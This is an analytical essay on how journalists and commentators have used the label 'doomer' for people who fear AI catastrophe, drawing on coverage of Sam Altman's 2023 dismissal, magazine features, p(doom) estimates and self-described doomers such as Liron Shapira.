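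The summary is limited as evidence. OODA Loop (2024) noted that OpenAI did not publish the report itself, so outsiders cannot check what the lawyers asked or what witnesses told them. The directors who commissioned the review also had reason to assure customers that the board had not removed Altman for making unsafe products. Two of them, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, later defended the company in an Economist article quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members*. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman, which leaves open whether safety played some part.

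Toner, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman, was defending that decision, while the new directors were defending him. Their agreement that the problem was trust is therefore stronger evidence than either account alone.

More evidence came in May 2026, when witnesses testified in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a profit-making company. A jury later rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026). Toner described "a pattern of behavior, so no one single cause", involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). Sutskever's evidence is especially useful because some of it dates from before the dismissal. He confirmed that in 2023 he had written a memo for the board describing a "consistent pattern of lying" and accusing Altman of setting executives against one another. CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* reported that the memo ran to 52 pages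 and that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year.

But safety was relevant to the complaints about honesty. Sutskever testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. Murati said in her deposition that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, and that she did not believe this was true (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). A director who learned of such an incident might have objected to the false statement, the missed safety review, or both.

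Sutskever also confirmed that, after the dismissal, the remaining directors met Anthropic to discuss a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He said he was "not excited" about merging. The meeting is the best single piece of evidence for the two-camp story, since The Economist had named Anthropic's chief executive as a doomer. It shows that the directors were willing to hand OpenAI to people known for worrying about AI, but not why they had dismissed Altman, and by then they urgently needed someone to run the company.

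Fear of catastrophe helps explain why people like Toner and Sutskever cared about OpenAI's mission and thought it so important that the chief executive tell the board the truth. It is a poor explanation for the decision to dismiss Altman. Nobody has produced evidence that the four directors thought AI more dangerous than Altman did, or that they dismissed him to slow AI down. Reporters could not have known most of this on the weekend of the dismissal, but they did have the board's stated reason, which later evidence largely supports.

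### Objections to the two camps

Some writers objected within days. On 29 November, The Gazelle's *Microsoft Scores Temporary Coup at OpenAI* (2023) criticised a "misguided narrative" of accelerationism against altruism and argued that Microsoft had benefited from it. The newsletter article *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI* described how rumoured explanations had spread in the absence of a satisfying one from the board. One of the most prominent set effective altruists against e/acc.

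Gina Helfrich, who works on the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, objected to whom the two labels left out. In *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, she argued that both camps believe AGI is close, which she doubts. Like the AI ethics critics whom The Atlantic had quoted in June, she wanted regulators to concentrate on present harm, such as the distress of gig workers hired to clean up AI models and the water and carbon that the models use. She thought talk of abundance was as much of a distraction as talk of extinction. The political scientist Henry Farrell made a related complaint in The Economist itself. In *The Singularity is Nigh!* (2023), he noted that the organisers of the British government's AI summit that November had given the main event to existential risk and AI's promise, and that questions about communities and power had ended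 up at fringe meetings.

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) criticised a different division, between two groups of researchers who want AI developed responsibly. The stereotype is that one group, Ethics, cares about social harms such as discrimination and the other, Alignment, cares about extinction, which they call a false binary. The groups do differ, most of all over how likely AI is to escape human control, but neither trusts technology companies to regulate themselves, and they support many of the same policies. People also disagree about much else, including whether powerful open-source models are dangerous, and their answers do not divide neatly between the groups. Bristow and colleagues list e/acc as one of many further identities, along with security specialists, libertarians and the open-source community.

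Their paper is therefore not a direct reply to The Economist, whose boomers belong to neither group. But the same objection applies to The Economist's two labels, which combine at least three questions: whether AI could destroy humanity, whether governments should regulate it more strictly, and whether companies should publish their models. Yes-or-no answers to these questions allow eight combinations, and the labels cover only two. Altman answered yes to the first two questions while racing to release products. Shear feared AGI but was enthusiastic about nearly every other technology, and by December he told Mercury that he was "not that into slowing down right now" because human-level AI was not close enough. The Economist recognised some exceptions, such as Meta, a very large company that published its models.

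Bristow and colleagues also warned that sorting people into exclusive camps makes them easier to stereotype and leaves less room for mixed opinions. They thought journalists and social media overstated the conflict, and that people might come to behave like the stereotypes. The reaction to the dismissal gives this some support, since Beff Jezos was advising people to choose directors by camp before anyone outside the boardroom knew whether the camps had influenced the decision.

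The use of only two labels, "doomers" and "boomers", is defensible because a short news story may not have room for more. On 21 November NPR, the American public radio network, broadcast an item of less than five and a half minutes, transcribed by WSHU (2023). The presenter, Michel Martin, had to tell listeners that OpenAI had had three chief executives in as many days and that Microsoft had hired the first of them. She then used The Economist's two words, explained that "boomers" did not mean baby boomers, and asked a guest what the divide was about. Listeners would have struggled to follow eight categories. She was also careful to attribute the idea of a larger conflict to people who followed the industry.

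Lack of space justifies using two names for a many-sided disagreement, but not presenting that disagreement as the cause of Altman's dismissal, because "the board says he was not candid with it" is just as short. The South Korean newspaper The Asia Business Daily repeated The Economist's labels, "doomers" and "boomers", a day before NPR did, and its headline, *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War*, stated the causal link as a fact.

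Both labels stayed in use after the crisis. A year later, Hays (2024) called Andreessen an AI "boomer" and people who worried about safety "doomers" in the Fortune article *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*. By then, Toner had denied more than once that she had acted to slow OpenAI down, but a magazine still counted her among the doomers in 2025.

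## Whom two magazines called doomers, 2024 and 2025

Two long magazine articles about people who fear AI relied on the word "doomer", although magazine writers can spend months on an article and have room to explain what each person believes. Reporters covering the OpenAI crisis had only hours. Andrew Marantz's article appeared in The New Yorker in March 2024, and Garrison Lovely's in MIT Technology Review in December 2025. The two writers had different ideas of who counted as a doomer, and Matteo Wong, who wrote about some of the same people for The Atlantic in August 2025, had another.

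### A subculture in Berkeley

*Among the AI Doomsayers* (Marantz, 2024) describes a subculture of AI researchers, most of them in Berkeley, who argue about whether AI will improve human life enormously or end it. According to a reader's blog post, *New Yorker article on AI debate* (2024), Marantz called the pessimists "AI safetyists" or "decelerationists", and "AI doomers" when they feel especially pessimistic. Their opponents, the "techno-optimists" or "effective accelerationists", think the worry about existential risk is "a kind of mass hysteria" and expect interstellar travel and an end to disease if the worriers get out of the way.

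Of the names for the pessimists, "safetyist" refers to the field a person works in, "decelerationist" to a policy, and "doomer", as Marantz introduced it, to a mood, which can pass. His sense is close to the one on 4chan, where a person could be a doomer by temperament, though the Berkeley pessimists also had a forecast. A LessWrong commenter on Landau-Taylor's essay argued that most organisations working on AI policy were not seeking a pause, so plenty of safetyists are not decelerationists.

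Neither of the article's headlines kept the distinction. The online version, published on 11 March, was headlined "Among the AI Doomsayers", and the print version, in the issue dated 18 March, was headlined "O.K., Doomer". "Doomsayer" is an older word for someone who announces disaster, and does not suggest that the person has given up. But the web headline applied it to the whole subculture, whatever its members' mood, and "among" made Marantz sound like an outsider visiting them. The print headline played on the dismissive "OK, boomer", as Grist had done about climate change four years earlier. Readers who saw only that headline would have expected Marantz to dismiss the pessimists.

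Some people sympathetic to the pessimists liked Marantz's article, *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*. A user who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post with the same title, found it "surprisingly good", honest, balanced and funny. The user thought Marantz took no position on AI safety but portrayed the field favorably. The Center for AI Safety, which had published the 2023 statement on extinction, linked to the article on its website.

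The same user mentioned one dissenter, Paul Crowley, who appears in the article and published a response to it. He was mostly concerned that Marantz had focused on the people he interviewed at the expense of their ideas. The LessWrong author who wanted to retire "doomer" had had the same worry. But Marantz had set out to portray a subculture, which he could hardly have done without writing mainly about its members.

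Marantz did give an idea of the group's size, writing that a few hundred people were working full time to save the world from an AI catastrophe. Some advised governments or companies, and others worked on technical problems, chiefly how to make sure, before anyone builds very capable machines, that they will share human interests. The 2023 survey suggests that many more people think extinction is plausible, including about half of AI researchers.

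### A different p(doom)

Marantz also explained p(doom) to his readers. In the words that the blog post quotes, it is the probability that, "if AI does become smarter than people", it will annihilate everyone, whether on purpose or by accident. The "if" makes a large difference to the number. Write A for the event that AI becomes smarter than people, and D for the disaster. Marantz defined p(doom) as P(D | A), the chance of disaster given that such an AI exists. Many of the estimates that people quote are for P(D), the chance of disaster all told. If the disaster can only come about through such an AI, the two are related by

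P(D) = P(A) × P(D | A).

Bengio's estimate shows how far apart the two probabilities can be. He put the chance of catastrophe at about 20 per cent and the chance of human-level AI within a decade at 50 per cent. Dividing the first by the second gives a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe if human-level AI arrives in that time. A reporter using Marantz's definition could therefore give Bengio's p(doom) as 40 per cent rather than 20, though his views were the same. The match is rough, because Bengio was thinking of large-scale harm and Marantz of the death of everyone. A writer who used a number to decide who is a doomer would first have to say whether it was the overall chance of catastrophe or the chance if human-level AI arrives.

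The blogger's post reports that safetyists commonly answer "What's your p(doom)?" by naming the moment when AI achieves AGI, though p(doom) is a probability. The mistake is probably the blogger's own, but it supports Isaac King's advice to keep p(doom) out of conversations with a general audience.

The blogger was not put off by the headline or the label, and ended up thinking that pessimism about AI might be in order, though for a different reason from the one that worried Marantz's subjects. The blogger complained that the article concentrated on what AI would do and neglected what people would do with it, and recalled that most early atomic physicists had not thought their work had anything to do with weapons. In the blogger's view, AI systems would have only the moral codes that people programmed into them, and some people would want destructive ones. This is also a forecast of possible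 catastrophe, but none of Marantz's three names obviously fits someone who holds it.

### The Atlantic's fatalists

Wong had also written The Atlantic's June 2023 article, which had "doomerism" in a headline but nowhere in the text. Two years later he used the label in his own text, writing that Nate Soares of MIRI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, "along with other AI doomers", had repeatedly and rather dramatically warned that AI could go rogue, with apocalyptic results. He gave no minimum estimate of the risk and did not mention where they lived or whom they knew. In this passage, a doomer is someone who has publicly warned of the danger.

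In 2025, Wong wrote that the doomers were "tilting closer and closer to a sort of fatalism". Soares told him "We've run out of time" to put sufficient technological safeguards in place, because the industry was moving too fast. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, said that people were two years away from something they could lose control over and that the companies "still have no plan" to prevent it. Wong also cited "AI 2027", a long scenario published that April, in which AI becomes all-powerful by 2027 and then extinguishes humanity.

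"Fatalism" would make these people doomers in the sense used in climate articles, but the quotations only partly support the word. Soares had given up on one remedy, technical safeguards. Wong himself went on to say that all that was left was to raise the alarm, which is pointless unless somebody can still act on it. Tegmark, in complaining that companies had no plan, likewise assumed that they could make one.

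The headline, "The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier", implied that being a doomer is a matter of degree. The line beneath it, which Wong may not have written, described "the industry's apocalyptic voices" as becoming "more panicked—and harder to dismiss". Panic does not fit easily with fatalism, since a person who has accepted the end has little reason to panic. Soares, Hendrycks and Tegmark also do not speak for the industry, because each leads a non-profit organisation that criticises it. But by calling them "harder to dismiss", the magazine conceded, as earlier headlines about doomers seldom had, that the label was no reason to stop listening to them.

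### Twenty interviews

Lovely, a journalist who had nearly finished a book on AI, reprinted the opening of his article in his newsletter, Obsolete, under the title *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. MIT Technology Review had invited him to contribute to a set of stories, and his feature became a collection of interviews. He talked to 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety and governance, including Hinton, Bengio, Toner, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of "AI 2027".

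"It's a weird time to be an AI doomer," the article begins. Lovely described doomers as a "small but influential community" of researchers, scientists and policy experts who believe that AI could get so good that it would be very bad for humanity. They warn of an existential risk, commonly expect the danger to follow the creation of AGI, and argue that without more regulation the industry could rush towards systems it cannot control. He continued to call them "doomers", though he noted that many of them would be more likely to call themselves advocates for AI safety than "literal doomsayers".

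Taken alone, the belief that AI "could" be disastrous would cover Sam Altman and any researcher who gives a p(doom) of 5 per cent. Lovely's use of "small" shows that he had fewer people in mind, and the 20 interviews suggest he meant those who work on the problem or campaign about it. In practice, then, a doomer in Obsolete is a prominent member of the AI safety field.

Toner is an example of how that widens the word. In his introduction, Lovely quotes her as saying that if AGI were possible in even the next 30 years it would matter enormously, and that a lot of people should be working on it. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 per cent could agree with both points. Hinton's interview appears under the heading "The Nobel laureate who's not sure what's coming", which doesn't fit the label "doomer" if the word implies certainty. He told Lovely that the biggest change of the past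 few years was that people who are hard to dismiss had begun to call AI dangerous. His example was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had been with him in China to explain the danger to the party secretary of Shanghai, a member of the Politburo.

Lovely's list of what "the doomer crowd" had achieved would also surprise readers who associated the word with giving up. He credited it with influencing the Biden administration's AI policy and organising prominent calls for international "red lines" that AI developers should not cross. Some of its members had won science's most prestigious awards, which gave them a bigger audience.

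### Whether doom has to be soon

Lovely wanted to know whether recent events had changed the doomers' minds. Investors and journalists were talking about an AI bubble. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August 2025 after much advance praise from Altman. It disappointed many users, perhaps unfairly, since it set records on standard tests. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had said that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", and his colleague Sriram Krishnan had said that the idea of imminent AGI was now "effectively proven wrong".

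Nobody in Lovely's introduction complains about being called a doomer. Some of the 20 were keen to correct misconceptions about "the doomer world", and the one he describes is that AGI must be just around the corner. Critics routinely mocked them for predicting this, and they replied that it had never been essential to their case. Russell said the case "isn't about imminence". Most of the 20 thought dangerous systems were slightly further off than they had thought a year earlier, and Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, was thankful for the extra time.

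The arithmetic of p(doom) supports them. If AGI arrives later than people expected, the chance of a disaster within any fixed period falls, because AGI is less likely to exist by then. Suppose someone gives a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI within ten years and a 50 per cent chance of disaster if it comes. The chance of disaster on the ten-year forecast is then 25 per cent. If disappointment with GPT-5 persuades this person to halve the chance of human-level AI, that figure falls to 12.5 per cent. The chance of disaster once such an AI exists is still 50 per cent, unless people use the delay to make AI safer, which is why Ladish was glad of it. Sacks and Krishnan had an argument against AGI arriving soon, and would have needed a separate one to show that it would be safe whenever it came.

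But the dates their critics cited came from the doomers themselves. Tegmark had told Wong in August that loss of control was two years away, and Kokotajlo's scenario had a year in its title. Anyone who learned about doomers from Tegmark and Kokotajlo could reasonably have concluded that imminence was a large part of the case. Toner took a longer view, telling Lovely that people in AI had for many years expected AGI to take many decades, and that by 2025 most predictions fell between a few years and 20. A delay of a year or two in the most urgent forecasts is small compared with that shift.

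Lovely's interviewees seemed less desperate than Wong's. They were relieved to have more time and frustrated that some people in power were pushing policy the other way. Kokotajlo thought AI policy was getting worse, and called the remarks by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". The interviewees worried that the European Union's AI Act, California's new AI safety law and the interest of some members of Congress would suffer because Washington was overreacting to what they saw as a short-term disappointment. Mood is a poor test of who is a doomer if it can change so much in four months, or from one selection of interviewees to another. Obsolete is better evidence than Wong's account about the group as a whole, because Lovely drew on 20 people, although he too chose the best-known names.

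### How each writer chose

The table compares the apparent reasons the three magazines called people doomers. None of the writers gave explicit criteria, so these reasons are inferences from how each one introduced and used the word.

| | The New Yorker, March 2024 | The Atlantic, August 2025 | MIT Technology Review, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | pessimists in a Berkeley subculture | Soares, Hendrycks and others who warn of catastrophe | 20 people in AI safety and governance, including Hinton, Bengio and Toner |
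| Estimate | no minimum | no minimum | no minimum; AI "could" be disastrous |
| Social circle | central | not mentioned | a "small but influential community" |
| Policy view | "decelerationists" as an alternative name | none required | more regulation |
| Mood | especially pessimistic | panicked, close to fatalism | undeterred |
| Self-description | unclear who chose the names | not mentioned | many prefer "advocates for AI safety" |
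| Headline | "doomsayers" online, "doomer" in print | "doomers" | "doomers" |

If the magazines had required a minimum estimate of 80 per cent, the threshold that some people on LessWrong had in mind, Hendrycks would still have qualified on the figure he gave in 2023. Bengio would not have, and Hinton's published estimates would not have shown that he did, so the magazines would have lost their most famous examples. They would also have had to ask each person for an estimate and explain what it measured.

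The trade publication TechTarget defined the term much more narrowly and was more open about its tone. It applied "AI doomerism" to a "particularly extreme subset" of the people concerned about existential risk and AGI, with Yudkowsky as its example, and noted that speakers often use the term dismissively and sometimes of themselves. One interviewee said they had never heard anyone in AI safety call themselves a doomer. Readers who relied on TechTarget's definition would be surprised to find Toner in MIT Technology Review's collection. Lovely indicated, in his remark about "advocates for AI safety", that many of his subjects would choose another name. He did not say that their opponents used "doomer" as an insult, although he quoted Sacks doing so a few paragraphs later.

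Lovely saw that views on policy alone would not separate the camps. He put the AI ethics critics, who also favour regulation, in a separate camp because they often regard AGI as science fiction or a scam. He therefore described three camps in MIT Technology Review, one more than The Economist had in 2023.

The podcast *The Last Invention* also divides people into three groups, but along different lines. Its sixth episode, "The AI Doomers", is followed by "The Scouts" and "The Accelerationists". The scouts are the game theorist Liv Boeree and the philosopher William MacAskill, who describe a "narrow path" through the AI arms race. MacAskill helped to found effective altruism, the movement whose members accelerationists have called doomers since 2023, and he would very probably be a doomer under Lovely's definition. The podcast's producers evidently kept the word for people with less hope or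 more drastic remedies, and gave the others a friendlier name.

### Reasons and rules

Neither Marantz nor Lovely appears to have said publicly why he or his editors settled on "doomer". Lovely explained in his newsletter how his article came about and why he wrote it as interviews, but used the word there without comment. He presumably chose the newsletter post's title himself, so it would be wrong to blame only the magazine's editors. Just below the title, he said the interviews were about the state of AI safety and why these people were "still worried", so he had plainer words available.

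In *Hype Correction*, a description of the larger project written for a journalism award, MIT Technology Review recalls promises that AI would solve climate change, reach human-level intelligence and free people from work, and says that its editors wanted to examine them as doubts grew in 2025. These are mostly optimists' promises. By including the doomers, the editors treated the fear of AGI as something that might need correcting along with the hopes for it, since both depend on AI becoming far more capable. This explains why the magazine asked in the article whether the doomers felt chastened, but not why it called them doomers.

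A rule in the stylebook of the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency, might have settled the matter, since many newsrooms follow it. The stylebook's editors have added guidance on AI several times. Meir announced the first set in 2023, in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. In it, the AP asked journalists to beware of developers' far-fetched claims and to avoid "focusing entirely on far-off futures" at the expense of present concerns. This advice concerns how much attention to give the danger of extinction, and the AI ethics critics would approve of it. The announcement does not cover what to call the people who warn of that danger.

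*AI*, an online guide for writers and communicators, reprints ten of AP's entries, from "algorithm" to "training data", and "doomer" is not among them. This is weak evidence by itself, since the guide offers only a selection. AP does address claims about the future in its entry on artificial general intelligence, where it tells writers to "consider the source and their motivations". *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) lists the new AI terms in AP's next edition, published in May 2026, as "AI agent", "AI slop" and "vibe coding". "Doomer" was again missing, three years after it had reached headlines.

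AP's editors advise writers to avoid "vibe coding" outside quotations and to choose clearer language. In May 2023 they gave similar advice about "woke", a word that first meant being alert to racial and other injustice and that conservatives in particular had turned into an insult. Lee (2023), in *AP Stylebook issues woke new guidance for journalists*, quoted the instruction to avoid it "other than in direct quotations". "Doomer" is both unclear, like "vibe coding", and derogatory, like "woke", so the case for a similar rule is at least as good.

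The case against an AP rule on the word is that reporters need a short noun. "People who fear that AI could cause human extinction" is accurate but too long for most headlines, and "advocates for AI safety" does not tell a stranger which danger they mean. Many of the people called doomers also seem to mind the word less than conservatives' targets minded "woke". The Effective Altruism Forum user who praised Marantz's article, for example, did not object to its title. Magazines such as The New Yorker also have their own house style, so AP could not have bound them.

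Applied to "doomer", the rule for "woke" would have kept the word out of journalists' own sentences but let them quote people who used it about others or themselves. Lovely could not have used his opening sentence, but he could still have quoted Sacks on "Doomer narratives". A reporter could also have gone on quoting Emmett Shear.

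## People who call themselves doomers

Emmett Shear called himself a doomer in a post on social media. Liron Shapira, a software engineer, entrepreneur and investor, calls himself one on Doom Debates, the online show he started in mid-2024, where he argues with guests about whether AI will wipe out humanity. In March 2025 he republished, under the title *How an AI Doomer Sees The World*, an interview he had given to another podcast. He also took the doomer's side against a software engineer in an episode of the show titled "DOOMER vs. BUILDER".

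Other people have usually defined the word. The interviewer Donal O'Doherty, in Doom Debates' *Liron Debunks The Most Common "AI Won't Kill Us" Arguments*, told listeners that Shapira considers himself a doomer, meaning he worries about the threat from AI if it reaches superintelligence. Someone who debated him at Manifest, a forecasting conference, took the word to mean that he puts the chance of disaster at roughly 50 per cent. The first definition would fit many more people who do not think of themselves as doomers than the second would.

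### Shapira's estimate

In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, an interview from June 2026, Shapira put his p(doom) by 2050 at 50 per cent. By doom he means that people permanently lose more than 99 per cent of the value the future could have held. He also offered a simpler definition, that there will be less value in the future than there is now. Extinction would count as doom, and so would a future in which a few people survive with almost nothing.

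He said he could easily move his estimate by tens of points, and that he says 50 partly to show that he finds people who say 0.01 overconfident. He thinks any two-digit estimate is reasonable and called 12 per cent sane. He also described Hinton as a doomer at about 20 per cent, well below the 80 per cent that some people on LessWrong had in mind.

In the same interview he called himself "totally a nuclear doomer", because he puts the chance of a nuclear war that sends humanity back to the Stone Age at 1 per cent a year. That sounds small, but if the risk stays constant for the 24 years to 2050, the chance of at least one such war is

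1 − 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.21.

Hinton, whom he calls an AI doomer, gives about the same figure, so he may be using the word fairly consistently, for anyone who sees something like a one-in-five chance of ruin. But a few sentences later he said he might be tempted to become a nuclear doomer if he were not "doing AI doom". That suggests a second meaning, in which a doomer campaigns about a danger as well as believing in it.

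Shapira has children and still plans for retirement, though he is more comfortable spending money early than he would otherwise be. He expects AI to be wonderful for the economy until it escapes human control, and calls himself a techno-optimist in the short term. He does not always use the word "doomer". In *I Raised an AI Investor's P(Doom) Live On Air* (Shapira, 2026), he thanked the host of an investing show for letting him bring its audience "a little dose of AI realism".

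### Why he accepts the word

Shapira gave his reason on 4 February 2026 in *What Dario Amodei Misses in "The Adolescence of Technology"*, a conversation with Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI. He said he thought the label would be "workable" because ordinary people do not find the belief behind it strange. When he asks people with no technical background whether AI might go rogue and kill everybody, he said, about three-quarters of them nod along, and some had told him on camera that they expected it. He did not think people who heard such a forecast would dismiss the speaker as a nut.

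His figure is a rough impression, and his question was a leading one. He also conceded that the people who agree with him may not worry much about it. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. People can agree with a forecast and still be wary of someone who is always talking about it. Shapira has good reason to think that strangers will hear him out, but this does not show that they consider "doomer" a neutral word.

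He accepts the name but rejects some of what critics associate with it. He told Stewart he was "always deeply offended" when people called doomers religious, and said that people like him raise the alarm because they think humanity can still switch AI off. Stewart agreed, saying that if he believed doom was inevitable he "would just be relaxing".

Asked for a single number, Stewart put his p(doom) at 75 per cent, compared with Shapira's 50. He put the chance of disaster at over 90 per cent if someone built superintelligence with present techniques. But he said of the label "I'm not a fan", and he tries not to spread it. He sympathised with journalists who need a quick way to refer to a group most readers have never heard of, and thought fighting the word was "kind of a hopeless battle". Shapira accepts the label despite his lower estimate, so a person's p(doom) is a poor guide to whether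 they will call themselves a doomer.

### Who else uses it

The best-known evidence that hardly anyone calls themselves a doomer comes from a TechTarget interview with Spencer Kaplan, an anthropologist and doctoral candidate at Yale who studies the AI community and has spent time among AI safety people in the San Francisco Bay Area. He said he had "never heard of anyone in AI safety" calling themselves a doomer. As an outside observer, he had no obvious reason to protect the group's reputation, and it was his job to notice what its members called themselves.

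The article is undated but mentions the 2023 statement on extinction as a past event, and Kaplan may have spoken before Doom Debates had much of an audience. A few people do call themselves doomers. One LessWrong user greeted others with "Hey, I'm a doomer", and Scott Alexander conceded in a 2023 title that he was one to some degree. But Shear ran a video-streaming company and Shapira came from software and investing, so neither contradicts a remark about people who work in AI safety.

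In the 2023 LessWrong thread about retiring the word, one commenter doubted that anybody called themselves a doomer. Another replied that some people did, either to save characters on Twitter or as "a sort of reclamation", usually after somebody else had used the word demeaningly. Someone who accepts the label in an argument online has little reason to use it with colleagues, which would explain how Kaplan could spend months among these people without hearing it.

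Prominent researchers mostly get the label from others. In June 2024 Tangermann, in *Researcher Estimates 99.9 Percent Chance AI Will Destroy Humankind*, placed Roman Yampolskiy "squarely in the doomer camp", but that was Tangermann's description. Shapira told Stewart that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI "really hate" the word and see it as a weapon against them. This account is second-hand, but Shapira admires Yudkowsky and had no motive to make it up, and it fits with Yudkowsky's attempt to popularise "AI notkilleveryoneism".

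Some people describe themselves in their own terms. In October 2026, Mint's *'I don't save for retirement now'* reported that Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, had told a podcast he was "an 'AI kills all humans' guy". He was joking that he does not expect AI to cause unemployment, because everyone will have a job until the moment before they die. He puts the chance of extinction within ten years above 50 per cent, and has paid nothing into his retirement account for about a decade. He said extinction was not inevitable and governments could prevent it by limiting how far companies scale AI up. Mint, not Soares, introduced the term "AI doomerism".

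Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University who signed the 2023 statement, appeared on the show in the spring of 2026. Shapira says Vardi calls himself "part of the resistance", and one chapter of the episode is titled "We're Not Doomed, 'We're Screwed'". The filmmaker Daniel Roher used a different label in the title of his documentary, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026). He told Democracy Now! that he was "really scared" and struggled to keep what he had learned apart from the rest of his life. Tristan Harris, whom Weiss-Blatt had judged to be a doomer in 2023, appeared beside him as an AI safety advocate.

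"Resistance" implies that the fight is still going on, and "apocaloptimist" expresses hope. Unlike "doomer", neither leaves a listener wondering whether the speaker has given up. But a stranger could not tell from these names that Soares, Vardi and Roher are worried about the same thing.

The people who call themselves doomers are mainly broadcasters, entrepreneurs and users of internet forums. Researchers and institute staff seldom do, probably because of incentives as well as taste. A broadcaster needs a word that viewers will recognise in a title, while a researcher who applies for grants or talks to officials has to persuade people who may already distrust the label.

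### How groups reclaim a name

The British campaign for women's votes is a well-documented example of reclaiming a label. In 1906 the Daily Mail used "suffragettes" for members of the Women's Social and Political Union, which Emmeline Pankhurst had founded in 1903. Campaigners for the vote were already known as suffragists, and the ending "-ette", as in "leatherette", made these women sound like a small or imitation version. The union's members, who heckled ministers and later broke windows and set fire to buildings, adopted the name. They joked that a suffragist just wanted the vote, while a suffragette, pronounced with a hard g, meant to get it. Sylvia Pankhurst used the name as the title of her 1911 history of the movement, and in 1912 the union launched a newspaper called The Suffragette.

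An insulting name identifies a group and conveys contempt for it. Reclaiming the name removes the contempt but still identifies the group. When members use the name proudly and often, listeners get used to hearing it from people who plainly mean no contempt, and an opponent who wants to insult them has to add something else. The suffragettes' union was well placed to do this because it could choose a name for its members and print it every week. The name also marked a real difference that they were proud of, their militancy. Moderate campaigners, led by Millicent Fawcett, already called themselves suffragists and kept that name, although many people now use "suffragette" for all of them.

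People worried about AI have no such organisation, and the closest thing they have to the newspaper is Shapira's show. He treats doom as a running joke. A jingle plays before he asks guests "What's your P(Doom)?", and he has added a trademark sign to the question. The common reasons for not worrying are stops on the "Doom Train", where guests can get off. One episode comes with a song called "1 Way Ticket (to the Doom)". He has also tried to reclaim another insult, telling the hosts of a rationalist podcast that "Fearmongering gets a bad rap". The web address of an episode from April 2026, in which he talked about Senator Bernie Sanders, contains the words "bernie sanders goes doomer", which he meant as a welcome.

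Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, told TechTarget that "doomer" was "basically a group signifier" that showed the speaker belonged with the accelerationists. Shapira's effort to reclaim the word can succeed only if listeners can no longer guess a speaker's side from it. His programme weakens that signal for its viewers, but politicians and investors who use the word as an insult can reach many more people.

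The suffragettes agreed with their critics that they were militant, but hardly any of the people called doomers accept their critics' claim that they believe catastrophe is certain and have given up. Even without the contempt, "doomer" would still misdescribe them to anyone who knows the word from climate articles. To reclaim the word, they would have to change its meaning as well as its tone.

### The "doomer influencers"

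In April 2026 The Washington Post reported on a drive to recruit video makers to warn the public about AI. None of the video makers in the article calls themselves a doomer. The people who use the word are opponents of the AI safety movement, including political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump, and Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who blamed rhetoric from "doomers" for a Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the article as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, with the phrase "doomer influencers" in the web address but not in the text.

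The report opens at an event in Berkeley for the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who already made videos about subjects such as romance novels, climate change and technology tips. During the programme, 60 per cent of their posts had to be about AI's effects on society, such as automation at work or extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about work and jobs, and about 70 per cent of her audience are women.

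The money comes from organisations that fear extinction:

- The Future of Life Institute had paid for 30 projects since starting a digital media programme the year before, and planned to spend $100,000 a month.
- ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays established video makers to cover the subject. All the videos on its own channel had received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration had 1.6 million.

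*The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, by Frame's founder, reports that the programme chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants. They produced over 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views, and 60 per cent of the fellows later received funding or contracts from groups including the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Seismic. The account never uses "doomer", though it lists Doom Debates among the mentors. Shapira, the best-known self-described doomer, gave a talk to the fellows, who do not call themselves doomers, and showed them highlights from his show.

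A second programme, Plz Don't Kill Us, which MIRI partly funded, went further in discouraging people from posing as doomers. In July 2026 nearly 60 people spent a month at a converted hotel in Berkeley, where they had to post a video every day on any subject. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that the organisers tried to keep the fellows from feeling that they should act like doomers to impress their mentors. One organiser, Ronny Fernandez, said he would encourage anyone who wanted to argue against taking extinction seriously. But the reporter watched hundreds of the videos and found none that made that argument. The fellows may have wanted to please their hosts, or people who doubted the danger may not have applied.

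When applications opened, Marc Andreessen wrote that the "inner party of AI doomerism" was a "Berkeley lifestyle grift" paid for with "dark money". MIRI's support was public, so "dark" was a poor description. The charge that rich backers were manufacturing a popular movement had more basis, and one fellow, Camden, conceded that the programme technically fit that description.

### Gains and costs

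A person who says "I'm a doomer" doesn't need to explain which debate they belong to. Accepting the word also allows jokes and keeps opponents from using it as an easy insult. But a group can be funny without the label, as the name Plz Don't Kill Us shows, and opponents who can no longer embarrass Shapira with the word can still use it on others.

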